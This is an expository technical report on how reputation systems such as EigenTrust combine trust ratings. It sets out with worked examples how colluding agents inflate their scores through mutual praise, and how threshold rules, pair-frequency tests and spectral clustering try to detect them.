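# Detecting collusion among agents from mutual trust scores, and how far those scores can be manipulated

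## How does a system turn ratings into reputation, and why does mutual praise raise it?

A reputation system is software that collects community members' opinions of one another and combines them into a score for each member. Online marketplaces, file-sharing networks and communities of software agents use these systems because their members often have to deal with strangers. On eBay, for example, buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, and in the early 2000s a member's score was the sum of their ratings from the last six months. In this section, "agent" means any member of such a community, human or software.

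Agents who want a better score than they deserve can agree to praise each other. This is a form of collusion, which is an agreement among agents to falsify ratings for their common benefit. For example, two sellers collude when they agree to post glowing reviews of sales that never took place. Agents who collude form a coalition. Some systems try to find coalitions by looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings. To see how that could work, we need to know what happens to a rating after an agent submits it.

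The survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and reputation. Trustworthiness is an objective quality of an agent, which a reputation system is meant to measure. Trust is one agent's belief that another will behave as expected. Reputation is the community's view of an agent. A seller may be trustworthy and have a poor reputation, or the reverse.

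The mathematics needs a little notation:

- The trust value t_ij is a number from 0 to 1 that states how far agent j trusts agent i. If t_21 = 0.75, agent 1 has a high opinion of agent 2.
- The trust matrix T is the table of all trust values. Row i holds the trust that agent i receives and column j the trust that agent j gives, so a community of 100 agents has a table of 100 rows and 100 columns.
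- The reputation r_i is the community's score for agent i, in which each opinion counts in proportion to the reputation of the agent who holds it. Praise from an agent with reputation 0.4 counts twice as much as the same praise from an agent with reputation 0.2.

### From an outcome to a flag

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, set out the series of calculations that later detectors build on. They consider a file-sharing network where some members share fake or damaged files.

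Agent 1 downloads a file from agent 2, which may or may not be authentic, and rates the download +1 if it was good or −1 if it was bad. The system adds up agent 1's ratings of agent 2, which gives the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. If agent 1 reports eight good files and two bad ones from agent 2, and two good files from agent 3, the totals are 6 for agent 2 and 2 for agent 3.

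The system then normalises these totals. It replaces any negative total with zero and divides each total by the sum of all the totals that agent 1 has given, which yields 6/8 = 0.75 for agent 2 and 2/8 = 0.25 for agent 3. Kamvar and colleagues normalise because a malicious agent could otherwise give its friends arbitrarily large totals. After normalisation, every agent has one unit of trust to distribute, however many ratings it submits.

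This step has drawbacks, which Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with one good file and four bad ones has a total of −3, which becomes 0, the same value as an agent that agent 1 has never met. The values are also relative, so two agents with equal shares of agent 1's trust may both be excellent or both be mediocre.

The system computes reputations from the normalised matrix. A detector then uses the trust values, the reputations or both to decide which agents to flag as colluding.

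Only the first link in this chain is a fact about what an agent did. The rating is a report, and the agent who writes it can write anything. In the simplest attack that Kamvar and colleagues simulated, malicious agents reversed the rating scale and gave each other credit for inauthentic files. Honest agents also have reasons to rate carelessly or not at all. Jurca and Faltings, in *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, assume that self-interested agents report truthfully only when explicit rewards outweigh what they could gain by lying.

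A derived signal is a quantity that a system computes from agents' reports, as opposed to an outcome that the operator verifies directly. Trust values, reputations, averages over a group of agents, and flags based on them are all derived signals. Wu and Konstantinidis draw much the same distinction between signals that users submit and signals that the system monitors itself. They give the example of a multi-agent system that checks by program whether an agent was where it claimed to be. A flag can be wrong even when every calculation between the rating and the flag is correct, because no step after the rating checks the file.

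A detector can flag honest agents or miss colluding ones, and two standard measures track these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged agents who collude. Recall is the share of colluding agents whom the detector flags. If a community contains 20 colluders and a detector flags 10 agents, 8 of whom collude, the detector's precision is 80% and its recall is 40%.

### The reputation equation

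Reputation as defined above looks circular. An agent's score depends on the scores of its raters, whose scores depend on those of their own raters, and so on around the community. The circle closes in a single equation, which Marcianò, in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, and Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024), in *Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents*, both take as their starting point:

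Tr = r

Here r is the list of all reputations, which add up to 1, and each column of T also adds up to 1. Written out for one agent, the equation is

r_i = t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_in r_n

This is a weighted average of opinions, where t_ij is agent j's opinion of agent i, r_j is the weight of that opinion, and the weights sum to 1. Kamvar and colleagues state that the weighting relies on the assumption that agents who provide good files are also likely to rate others honestly.

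Three agents are enough to show how to solve the equation. Agents 1 and 2 divide their trust as in the download example, and agent 3 splits its trust evenly.

| | given by agent 1 | given by agent 2 | given by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| trust in agent 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| trust in agent 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| trust in agent 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Start by giving everyone the same reputation, 1/3, and multiply by T. Agent 1 gets 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.417, agent 2 gets the same, and agent 3 gets 0.25 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.167. Feed these results back in and multiply again, and keep going:

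| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.198 |
| limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At the limit, multiplying by T again leaves r unchanged, so Tr = r. For agent 1, 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The first round weights all opinions equally and gives agent 3 a score of 0.167. Agent 3's final score is higher, at 0.2, because the trust it receives comes from the two agents with the best reputations.

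Repeated multiplication also works quickly for large communities. In a simulated network of 1,000 agents, Kamvar and colleagues found that the values settled after fewer than ten rounds. But the method needs a connected community, in which chains of trust lead from every agent to every other. If the community splits into groups that place no trust in each other, the equation has many solutions and gives no basis for choosing among them.

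Reputation scores can also be interpreted as the result of a random walk, which makes the effect of collusion easier to see. A walker moves from agent to agent, picking each next stop at random in proportion to the trust that the current agent gives. An agent's reputation equals the fraction of time the walker spends there in the long run. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) point out in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that if the walker returns to an agent every ten steps on average, that agent's reputation is one tenth. An agent can therefore raise its own score by giving trust only to agents that send the walker straight back.

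### Why mutual praise pays

Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the three-agent example agree to inflate their ratings, so that each now gives the other 0.95 of its trust and leaves 0.05 for agent 3. Nobody's files have changed, and agent 3 rates as before. In the new solution, agents 1 and 2 each have a reputation of 0.476, and agent 3's reputation falls from 0.2 to 0.048.

A general formula for how large the effect can get follows from Tr = r alone. The short derivation below is original to this report. Suppose the community consists of a coalition and the honest agents outside it. Let R be the coalition's share of all reputation, so the honest agents hold 1 − R. Let x be the share of their trust that honest agents give to the coalition, and y the share of their trust that coalition members give to each other. Both x and y are averages weighted by reputation, so agents with more reputation count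 for more.

Adding up the reputation equation over all members of the coalition gives

R = x(1 − R) + yR

The first term is the reputation that flows in from honest agents, and the second is what the coalition passes back to itself. Solving for R gives

R = x / (x + 1 − y)

If outsiders barely trust a coalition, with x = 1%, the walker enters it about once in every hundred steps spent outside. The value of y determines how long the walker stays, which is 1/(1 − y) steps on average.

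| Trust kept inside the coalition (y) | Average stay, in steps | Coalition's share of all reputation (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |
| 100% | never leaves | 100% |

The coalition's reputation grows fastest in the last steps. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies it by about eight, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by more than five again. The gain compounds because each false rating in the weighted system also raises the weight of the next one, whereas on a site that only adds up ratings, a false rating adds just one point.

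However, mutual praise only multiplies the trust that the coalition receives from outside. If honest agents give the coalition no trust and any of the coalition's own trust goes to outsiders, then x = 0 and R = 0. Since x is an average weighted by reputation, it may also change slightly when the ratings change. The table is exact only if x stays at 1%, for instance because every honest agent gives the coalition that same share.

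Marcianò's worked example, a community of 12 agents in which agents 4 to 7 collude, can be used to check the formula. Summing the columns of the printed matrix shows that honest agents give the four colluders about 1% of their trust or slightly less, while the colluders give each other about 92% of theirs. The formula then puts the coalition's share of reputation between 9 and 10%, or a little over 2% for each member. Solving for the rest of the community gives five of the eight honest agents reputations of only 2 to 3%, so the colluders roughly match them despite receiving almost no trust from honest agents.

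Kamvar and colleagues simulated the extreme case, y = 100%. Each malicious agent gave all its trust to one other member of a closed chain, so a walker who entered could never leave. They report that forming such a group "heavily boosts" its members' trust unless the system also relies on pre-trusted agents, whom the operator vouches for in advance.

Google's original PageRank algorithm, which scores web pages by the links they receive, limits the damage more crudely. At each step the walker has some chance, typically 15%, of jumping to a random page instead of following a link, so no group of pages can trap it forever. Still, Hopcroft and Sheldon report that a page can often raise its score three- to fourfold by pairing with one other page, each linking only to the other. This happens because a walker that reaches the page moves back and forth between the two for about seven steps before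 it jumps, and about half of those visits are to the page itself.

### The pattern that detectors look for

Members of a coalition that relies on mutual praise have high mutual trust (the trust they give each other) and low outside trust (the trust they receive from everyone else) in the trust matrix. Marcianò searches for this combination, as do Cotronei and colleagues. It also appears in real markets. Li, Shen and Sapra examined a year of ratings from the shopping sites Amazon and Overstock in *Collusion Detection in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. They found that suspected colluders, whose collusion was not proven, rated each other highly, got low ratings from others and mostly worked in pairs.

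Agents can also show this pattern without colluding. Cotronei and colleagues first describe collusion as a common will to falsify trust measures, which requires intent. They later define it for their algorithm as high trust exchanged within a group that others trust little. Two honest specialists in an unpopular trade could fit the second definition without intending to falsify anything.

Detectors need to check for both high mutual trust and low trust from outsiders, because good agents who work well together also trust each other highly, and honest agents who are bad at their job also get little trust from outsiders. Marcianò's matrix contains both kinds of agent. Agents 1 to 3 give each other more than 80% of their trust, nearly as much as the colluders do, but agents 8 to 12 also give those three about 90% of theirs. A detector that used only mutual trust would flag the three most respected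 agents in the community.

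## How are pairs of colluding agents flagged from their mutual trust?

Marcianò combines high mutual trust and low outside trust in a rule with three thresholds, α, β and γ. The rule uses only the trust matrix T and has three steps.

1. Compare every trust value t_ij with the reverse value t_ji. Keep t_ij if it is at least α and the two values differ by at most β. Otherwise replace it with zero. The results form a second table, Z.
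2. Add up each agent's row in T, which gives all the trust the agent receives, and subtract its row in Z. This leaves the trust that the agent receives from everyone except its close partners. Call it the remaining sum, k_i.
3. Flag every agent whose remaining sum is at most γ.

In symbols:

z_ij = t_ij if t_ij ≥ α and |t_ij − t_ji| ≤ β, and 0 otherwise

k_i = (t_i1 + … + t_in) − (z_i1 + … + z_in)

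flag agent i if k_i ≤ γ

The threshold α selects trust large enough to be worth colluding for. β excludes one-sided trust, where an agent strongly trusts a popular agent that barely trusts it back. γ then excludes good agents that rate each other highly.

Each agent has one unit of trust to give, so the average agent receives one unit, whatever the size of the community. An agent with a remaining sum of 0.02 therefore gets very little trust from anyone but its partners.

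### The 12-agent example

In Marcianò's community of 12 agents, agent 4 colludes with agent 5, and agent 6 colludes with agent 7. Adding up the rows of the printed matrices gives these sums.

| Agent | All trust received | From mutual partners (Z) | Remaining sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.337 | 0.830 | 1.507 |
| 2 | 2.297 | 0.812 | 1.485 |
| 3 | 2.396 | 0.900 | 1.496 |
| 4 | 0.933 | 0.910 | 0.023 |
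| 5 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.955 | 0.930 | 0.025 |
| 7 | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.022 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0 | 0.252 |
| 9 | 0.199 | 0 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.243 | 0 | 0.243 |
| 11 | 0.290 | 0 | 0.290 |
| 12 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.233 |

Seven agents have entries in Z after the first step: the four colluders and the three best agents in the community, agents 1 to 3. The two groups are easy to tell apart by their remaining sums, because without their partners' trust scores agents 1 to 3 still have about 1.5 units of trust and the colluders have almost none.

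Marcianò does not state the values of α, β and γ, but the printed tables narrow them down. Z contains 0.382, agent 1's trust in agent 2, so α cannot be higher than that. It also contains a pair of values that differ by 0.07, so β must be at least 0.07. The lower limit on α depends on β. If β is below 0.22, it removes all the one-sided trust that agents 8 to 12 place in agents 1 to 3, and α only has to be above 0.04. If β is larger, an α above 0.32 is always enough.

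Any γ from 0.025 to just under 0.199 gives the right answer. At 0.2 the rule also flags agent 9, and at 0.3 it flags all five of the poorly rated honest agents. None of these five has a partner, so it makes little sense to accuse them of collusion. The rule flags them because its third step tests every agent, including those with no entry in Z. Marcianò's stricter verbal description requires all the conditions to hold at once. If we follow it and test only agents with an entry in Z, any γ from 0.025 to almost 1.485 gives the right answer.

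The colluders in this example are easy to detect because each gives about 90% of its trust to a single partner, while agents 1 to 3 split theirs between two. With an α of 0.5, Z would therefore contain only the colluders, and there would be no good agents left to clear with γ.

### Computing the thresholds from the matrix

*Improving the Effectiveness of Eigentrust in Computing the Reputation of Social Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example with 14 agents. Agents 8, 9 and 10 collude with one another, so each splits its trust between two partners, as the good agents 1 to 3 do. Mutual trust values run from 0.42 to 0.48 among the colluders and from 0.36 to 0.43 among the good agents. Because these ranges overlap, no value of α can separate the two groups, and the decision depends on outside trust.

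This version of the rule drops β and computes the other two thresholds from the data. For the equivalent of α, it takes the highest trust value that each of the 14 agents gives and uses the lowest of these, 0.21. With this threshold, every agent's favourite counts as highly trusted, so the first step misses no agent whose favourite returns its trust.

The equivalent of γ is the average remaining sum of the candidates, the agents who pass the first step. The good agents have remaining sums of 1.94, 1.89 and 1.73, and the colluders have 0.06, 0.04 and 0.07. The average is 0.96, and the three colluders fall below it.

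Anyone who implements this should be careful, because the printed formulas and pseudocode do not quite match the example:

- The formula for the first step omits the check that high trust is mutual, but the published figure of 0.96 only comes out if we apply it.
- The pseudocode tests every agent against the second threshold. With a threshold of 0.96, that would flag 11 of the 14 agents. No other threshold would fix this, since agent 11, who is honest and has no partner, has a lower remaining sum than agent 10, who colludes.
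- The pseudocode also puts agents above the second threshold into the malicious set, when the text says it should be those below.

Using an average as the threshold has a deeper problem: the rule flags at least one agent whenever there are any candidates, even in a community with no collusion, because some candidate is always at or below the average. If we remove agents 8, 9 and 10 from the example, agents 1 to 3 are the only candidates. Their average remaining sum is about 1.9, and the rule flags agent 3, one of the most trusted agents in the community. A fixed γ avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose it.

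Cotronei and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a well-filled matrix and would perform worse in sparse networks, where most agents have never dealt with each other. In their paper on groups of colluding agents, they add that the method fails when a community contains several separate groups, which is why they turned to clustering.

### Correcting reputations after a flag

After the rule flags some agents, the operator still needs to compute reputations that the collusion doesn't distort. Marcianò describes two ways to do this, and Cotronei and colleagues compare the same two.

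The first is to treat everyone who escaped the flag as a pre-trusted agent and run EigenTrust, the algorithm of Kamvar and colleagues. The reputation equation becomes

r_i = ω(t_i1 r_1 + … + t_in r_n) + (1 − ω)v_i

where v_i is zero for flagged agents and the same positive number for everyone else, chosen so that the v_i add up to 1. In terms of the random walk, the walker follows the ratings with probability ω and otherwise jumps to a random unflagged agent. Marcianò sets ω to 0.2, so the walker ignores the ratings four times out of five.

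The second way is to edit the matrix and leave the equation unchanged. The operator replaces the trust that suspects give each other with a tiny constant (0.00016 in the 12-agent example) and rescales their columns so that each adds up to 1 again. Cotronei and colleagues set the constant to 0.002 divided by the number of agents. The ratings given by honest agents do not change.

Marcianò plots the two sets of reputations for the 12-agent example. Solving the equations for the printed matrix gives approximate numbers, and we can also see what happens with ω = 0.85, the traditional value:

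| Correction | Good agents (1–3) | Poorly rated honest agents (8–12) | Colluders (4–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25–27% each | 2–3% each | 2.2–2.5% each |
| pre-trust, ω = 0.2 | 16% | 10–11% | 0.06% |
| pre-trust, ω = 0.85 | 25% | 4% | 0.8% |
| edited matrix | 27–29% | 2–3% | 0.2% |

Both methods push the colluders well below the honest agents. The main objection to pre-trust, raised both by Marcianò and by Cotronei and colleagues, is that it flattens the differences between honest agents. Without a correction, good agents have about ten times the reputation of poor ones, and pre-trust with ω = 0.2 reduces this to 1.5 times. But much of the flattening comes from the choice of ω. At 0.85 the ratio is still about six, although the colluders also keep more of their reputation. Cotronei and colleagues say their example uses 0.85, but their printed EigenTrust matrix corresponds to 0.2, so the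 flattening looks worse than it would at 0.85.

Agent 4 originally gave 89% of its trust to agent 5 and 3% each to agents 10, 11 and 12. As a side effect of editing the matrix, rescaling raises those three shares to 27% each. This does little harm, since agent 4's opinion now carries only 0.2% of the total weight.

I think the more important difference is what happens when the flags are wrong. A colluder that escapes the flag becomes pre-trusted under the first method and gets a guaranteed share of reputation, while under the second it just keeps what it had. An honest agent flagged by mistake loses its guaranteed share under the first method, but under the second it only loses trust from other flagged agents. An operator normally vouches for pre-trusted agents on independent grounds. In the first method, they have only passed a test on the ratings, so pre-trust adds no new evidence about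 who is honest.

### Counting how often two agents rate each other

The trust matrix does not record how many ratings each value is based on. Suppose two newcomers have made only one deal, with each other, and both were satisfied. Each gives the other all its trust, so their mutual trust is 1, their remaining sums are 0, and the three-threshold rule flags them whatever its thresholds are.

Li and colleagues avoid this by working with the ratings themselves. Every rating is +1 or −1, and an agent's reputation is the sum of the ratings it has received. Their method suspects agents i and j of colluding if all of the following hold over a set period:

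- Both agents have a reputation of at least T_R, the level at which the system treats an agent as trustworthy.
- Each has rated the other at least T_N times, where T_N is 20 a year.
- The share of positive ratings among those that j gave i, called a, is at least T_a.
- The share of positive ratings among those that everyone else gave i, called b, is below T_b.
- The last two conditions also hold with i and j swapped.

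The condition on b serves a similar purpose to γ, but b depends on how many customers were satisfied, not on how much trust they give. If an agent has 200 satisfied customers who each spread their trust evenly over 1,000 suppliers, it receives only 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 units of trust from them. That looks like a bad sign, but b is 100% because every customer was satisfied. The condition on reputation saves work by ignoring agents who haven't gained much from any collusion.

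The figure of 20 a year comes from Amazon, where Li and colleagues collected more than 2.1 million ratings of 97 booksellers. They found that a buyer typically dealt with the same seller once a year. A cut-off of 20 ratings flagged 18 sellers and 139 raters as suspicious. Two buyers had each rated one of these sellers more than 20 times. One always gave five stars and the other always gave one, so Li and colleagues took the first to be a partner and the second a rival. They report that the most active suspected pair exchanged 55 ratings in the year, compared with 15 for the most active normal pair. The cut-off had already sorted pairs by how often they rated, which weakens this gap as evidence.

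Buyers on Amazon rate sellers, but sellers don't rate buyers, so mutual praise can't appear there. To look for it, Li and colleagues turned to the auction site Overstock, where users could both buy and sell. They drew a graph of 500 randomly sampled users, linked those with more than 20 ratings between them, and found pairs but no closed groups of three or more. The method therefore looks only for pairs.

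However, a random sample of 500 from the site's roughly 100,000 users is a poor way to look for larger groups. The chance that it includes both members of a given pair is about 1 in 40,000. For all three members of a given trio, the chance is about 1 in 8 million, or 200 times smaller. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the file-sharing network Maze that found mostly pairs, which better supports the claim.

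The thresholds T_a and T_b are less settled. Li and colleagues suggest setting them from past data and report that a averaged 98.37 and b averaged 1.63 among suspicious pairs. The average for b is hard to believe, because the seller in the example above had 21,958 positive ratings and 2,037 negative ones, so about 91% of its ratings from other buyers must have been positive. The two averages also add up to exactly 100, which suggests that 1.63 may be the share of negative ratings within the pairs. If b was around 90% for these sellers, the test would miss the sellers it was based on unless T_b was very high.

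### The cost of checking every pair

In a community of n agents, suppose m are reputable enough to check. For each of these m agents, the basic method goes through up to n raters, and for each rater it adds up the ratings from everyone else, which takes up to n more steps. The number of steps therefore grows as mn². With 10,000 agents, 1,000 of them reputable, the method takes on the order of 100 billion steps.

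Li and colleagues propose a shortcut whose cost grows as mn, or about 10 million steps in the same community. Let N_i be the number of ratings that agent i has received and N_ij the number that came from j. Agent i's reputation is then

R_i = 2b(N_i − N_ij) + 2aN_ij − N_i

If a is at least T_a and b is at most T_b, the reputation must lie within these limits:

2T_a N_ij − N_i ≤ R_i ≤ 2T_b(N_i − N_ij) + 2N_ij − N_i

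The shortcut checks only whether R_i lies between the limits, without calculating a and b. The two versions gave the same results in the paper's simulations, but they are not equivalent. Every pair that meets the conditions on a and b falls within the limits, but so do some other pairs.

For example, let T_a be 90% and T_b be 30%, and take an agent with 100 ratings, 40 of them from one partner. The limits are −28 and 16. If 20 of the partner's 40 ratings and 33 of the other 60 are positive, the agent's reputation is 53 − 47 = 6. This is between the limits, so the agent meets the shortcut's test for collusion even though half of the partner's ratings are negative.

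The manager can find the exact value of b for every partner without the shortcut, by adding up each agent's ratings once and then subtracting that partner's ratings from the total. The amount of computation still grows only as mn.

### Discounting frequent ratings

When the method flags a pair, Li and colleagues set both reputations to zero, which is harsh when collusion is only suspected. Their earlier method, SocialTrust, reduces the weight of suspicious ratings instead. Li, Shen and Sapra describe it in *Leveraging Social Networks to Combat Collusion in Reputation Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks*. It first finds agents who rate each other unusually often, then looks at how they are connected. Frequent praise is suspicious if the two are socially distant or share few interests, or if they are close friends and the one being praised has a low reputation. Frequent bad ratings are suspicious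 if the two share many interests, since they may be competitors.

These patterns also come from Overstock, whose users could list their friends and interests. Li and colleagues looked at 450,000 transactions and found none between users more than four friendship links apart. On average, 88% of a user's purchases came from their top three product categories.

SocialTrust multiplies a suspicious rating by

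exp(−d²/2D² − s²/2S²)

Here d is the gap between the pair's social closeness and the rater's average closeness to the agents it has rated, and D is the difference between the highest and lowest closeness among those agents. s and S are defined the same way for shared interests. The further the pair's closeness and shared interests are from the rater's averages, the less the rating counts.

But the formula limits the discount. Since d can't exceed D and s can't exceed S, the multiplier never falls below e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so a colluder's 20 false ratings still count as at least seven. eBay's rule at the time was cruder but limited repeated ratings more tightly, counting at most one positive or negative rating a week from one user to another.

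## How are larger groups, and several groups at once, found?

The pair rule clears an agent that gets enough trust from agents other than its partners. It can fail when some of those other agents belong to a second coalition, because their false praise counts as outside trust.

Cotronei and colleagues give an example with eight agents in their paper on groups of colluding agents. Agents 3 and 4 form one coalition, and agents 5 and 6 form another. The other four are honest. Agents 1 and 2 are popular, but everyone gives agents 7 and 8 lukewarm ratings.

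| Trust in | by 1 | by 2 | by 3 | by 4 | by 5 | by 6 | by 7 | by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| agent 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| agent 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| agent 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| agent 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
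| agent 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| agent 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| agent 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Agent 3 receives 2.8 units of trust from agents other than its partner, and 1.9 of them come from agents 5 and 6, the second coalition. Without those two it would receive 0.9, about as little as agent 5. Honest agent 7 receives 2.4 units from agents other than agent 8. If a trust value of 0.4 counts as high, agents 7 and 8 are partners too, and any γ that flags agent 3 also flags agent 7. A higher α could avoid flagging the honest pair, but only because agents 7 and 8 happen to trust each other only moderately.

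The example is a little artificial because agents 5 and 6 trust agents 3 and 4 even more than they trust each other. That is odd if the two coalitions act independently, as Cotronei and colleagues assume.

### Why not check every group?

Applying the test for mutual and outside trust to every possible group of agents is impractical, because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. A community of 100 agents has about 10³⁰ possible groups. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026), which looks for colluding reviewers at scientific conferences, rules out checking every group for this reason.

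*A Collusion Mitigation Scheme for Reputation Systems* (Niknafs, Dorri Nogoorani and Jalili, 2015) reaches the same conclusion by treating a coalition as a clique, a set of agents in which every member is linked to every other. Finding large cliques is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every network. Small groups are manageable because 100 agents can form only 161,700 trios, but they can form about 17 trillion groups of ten.

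Detectors therefore sort the agents into a few clusters and test only those clusters. This makes the search feasible, but they may never properly test a coalition that the clustering splits up or merges with honest agents.

### Scoring how similar two agents are

To form clusters, the detector needs a measure of how closely any two agents belong together. Marcianò, Rosaci and Sarnè (2023), in *A Strategy to Detect Colluding Groups by Reputation Measures*, proposed a score that Cotronei and colleagues also use:

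s_ij = (t_ij + t_ji) / (2(0.1 + |t_ij − t_ji|))

The score for two agents is the average of their two trust values, divided by the sum of 0.1 and the difference between those values. The 0.1 prevents division by zero when the values are equal. Two agents who trust each other equally score ten times that trust value.

| Pair | Trust values | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (honest) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 |
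| 3 and 4 (colluding) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 and 6 (colluding) | 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 |
| 7 and 8 (honest) | 0.4 and 0.4 | 4 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 and 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 and 0.1 | 0.55 |

Adding the two trust values is simpler, but it mostly ignores who trusts whom. Agents 3 and 5 would get 1.05 and agents 7 and 8 only 0.8, although agent 3 barely trusts agent 5. Dividing by the gap between the two values puts agents 7 and 8 ahead, but it also has the strange effect of rating agents 2 and 6, who distrust each other equally, as more similar than agents 1 and 3.

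The score does not include outside trust. The honest pair {1, 2} and both coalitions all score 9, so the similarity scores cannot distinguish the honest pair from the coalitions. A later step uses reputation to do this.

As in the worked example, the score should be computed before the columns of the trust matrix are rescaled to add up to 1. In a rescaled matrix of 500 agents, the average trust value is about 0.002, so most gaps are negligible next to 0.1 and the score turns back into the simple sum.

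### Spectral clustering

The similarity scores define a network in which stronger links join more similar agents. To divide this network into groups with strong links inside and weak links between them, spectral clustering gives each agent a position in space so that strongly linked agents end up close together. It then groups agents by position.

Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, explains where the positions come from. Suppose we assign a number f_i to each agent i and charge a penalty for every pair:

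penalty = sum over all pairs of s_ij (f_i − f_j)²

The penalty is small if strongly linked agents have nearly equal numbers. Giving every agent the same number makes the penalty zero but doesn't separate the groups, so we also look for the next-best assignments that differ from this one and from each other. These assignments are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian matrix, and each one's eigenvalue measures its penalty. If the network has k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues are zero, and their eigenvectors can be chosen so that each is nonzero only for the agents in one group. In practice there are some links between groups, so this pattern is only approximate.

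Cotronei and colleagues use a version by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, which works as follows:

1. Add up each agent's similarity scores and put the totals on the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. With S as the table of similarity scores, compute the normalised Laplacian L = D^(−1/2)(D − S)D^(−1/2).
3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Each agent's row now holds its k coordinates.
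4. Rescale each row to length 1.
5. Group the rows into k clusters with the k-means algorithm.

The k-means algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each agent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its agents, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start. Only the eigenvector calculation in spectral clustering avoids this kind of problem, although Marcianò and colleagues say that spectral clustering itself does.

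The 2024 paper also has a misprint in step 2, where the second exponent is +1/2 instead of the −1/2 in both von Luxburg and the 2023 paper.

With k = 4, the clusters in the example are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. This grouping is correct, but it doesn't yet show which clusters are colluding.

### Removing clusters one round at a time

To decide that, Cotronei and colleagues compare the average reputation of each cluster with the cluster threshold δ:

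1. Solve the reputation equation Tr = r.
2. Average the reputations within each cluster.
3. Flag every cluster whose average is at or below δ.
4. Delete the flagged agents' rows and columns from the trust matrix.
5. Repeat from step 1 until all remaining clusters are above δ.

Each deletion also removes the ratings that the flagged agents gave to others, which changes the reputations but not the clusters.

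In the example, δ is 0.11. The paper gives the averages to two decimals. The figures below are this report's own arithmetic from the printed matrix, with each column rescaled to add up to 1:

| Cluster | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, honest | 0.201 | 0.249 | 0.316 |
| {3, 4}, colluding | 0.117 | 0.109 | removed |
| {5, 6}, colluding | 0.059 | removed | removed |
| {7, 8}, honest | 0.123 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
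| average over all remaining agents | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.25 |

In the first round, only agents 5 and 6 are below the threshold. After they are removed, six agents share the same total reputation instead of eight, so both honest pairs gain. Agents 3 and 4 still lose reputation because their main supporters are gone. They drop below 0.11 and are removed in the second round.

But the margin is tiny. The average for {3, 4} in round 2 is 0.1093, less than 0.001 below the threshold. The paper prints it as 0.10, which makes the result look safer than it is. It also prints 0.12 for both {3, 4} and {7, 8} in round 1, which hides how close a coalition and an honest pair are. Other values of δ give these results:

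| δ | Agents flagged | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.059 or less | none | misses both coalitions |
| 0.060 to 0.109 | 5 and 6 | misses agents 3 and 4 |
| 0.110 to 0.122 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 | none |
| 0.123 to 0.200 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | flags agents 7 and 8 |

The published result therefore holds only if δ is between about 0.109 and 0.123, which is a narrow range for an example designed to show the method working.

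A more basic problem is that the steps in the 2023 and 2024 papers check only a cluster's average reputation and never compare mutual trust with outside trust. Since k-means puts every agent into some cluster, honest agents without partners can end up in one with a low average and be flagged. A coalition can also share a cluster with popular agents who raise the average above δ, and so avoid being flagged.

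*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* groups reviewers by shared research interests and institutions, and tests each cluster for unusual scoring. It then discards innocent members from the most suspicious clusters, step by step, until only the colluding core is left. This last step could help here, since Cotronei's method removes whole clusters.

### Choosing the threshold and the number of clusters

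Marcianò and colleagues set δ to 0.46/n, where n is the number of agents, based on "some preliminary tests". Since the average reputation is 1/n, this flags clusters whose average reputation is less than 46% of the overall average. For eight agents, δ would be 0.0575. The lowest cluster average in the example is 0.059, so this formula would flag nobody.

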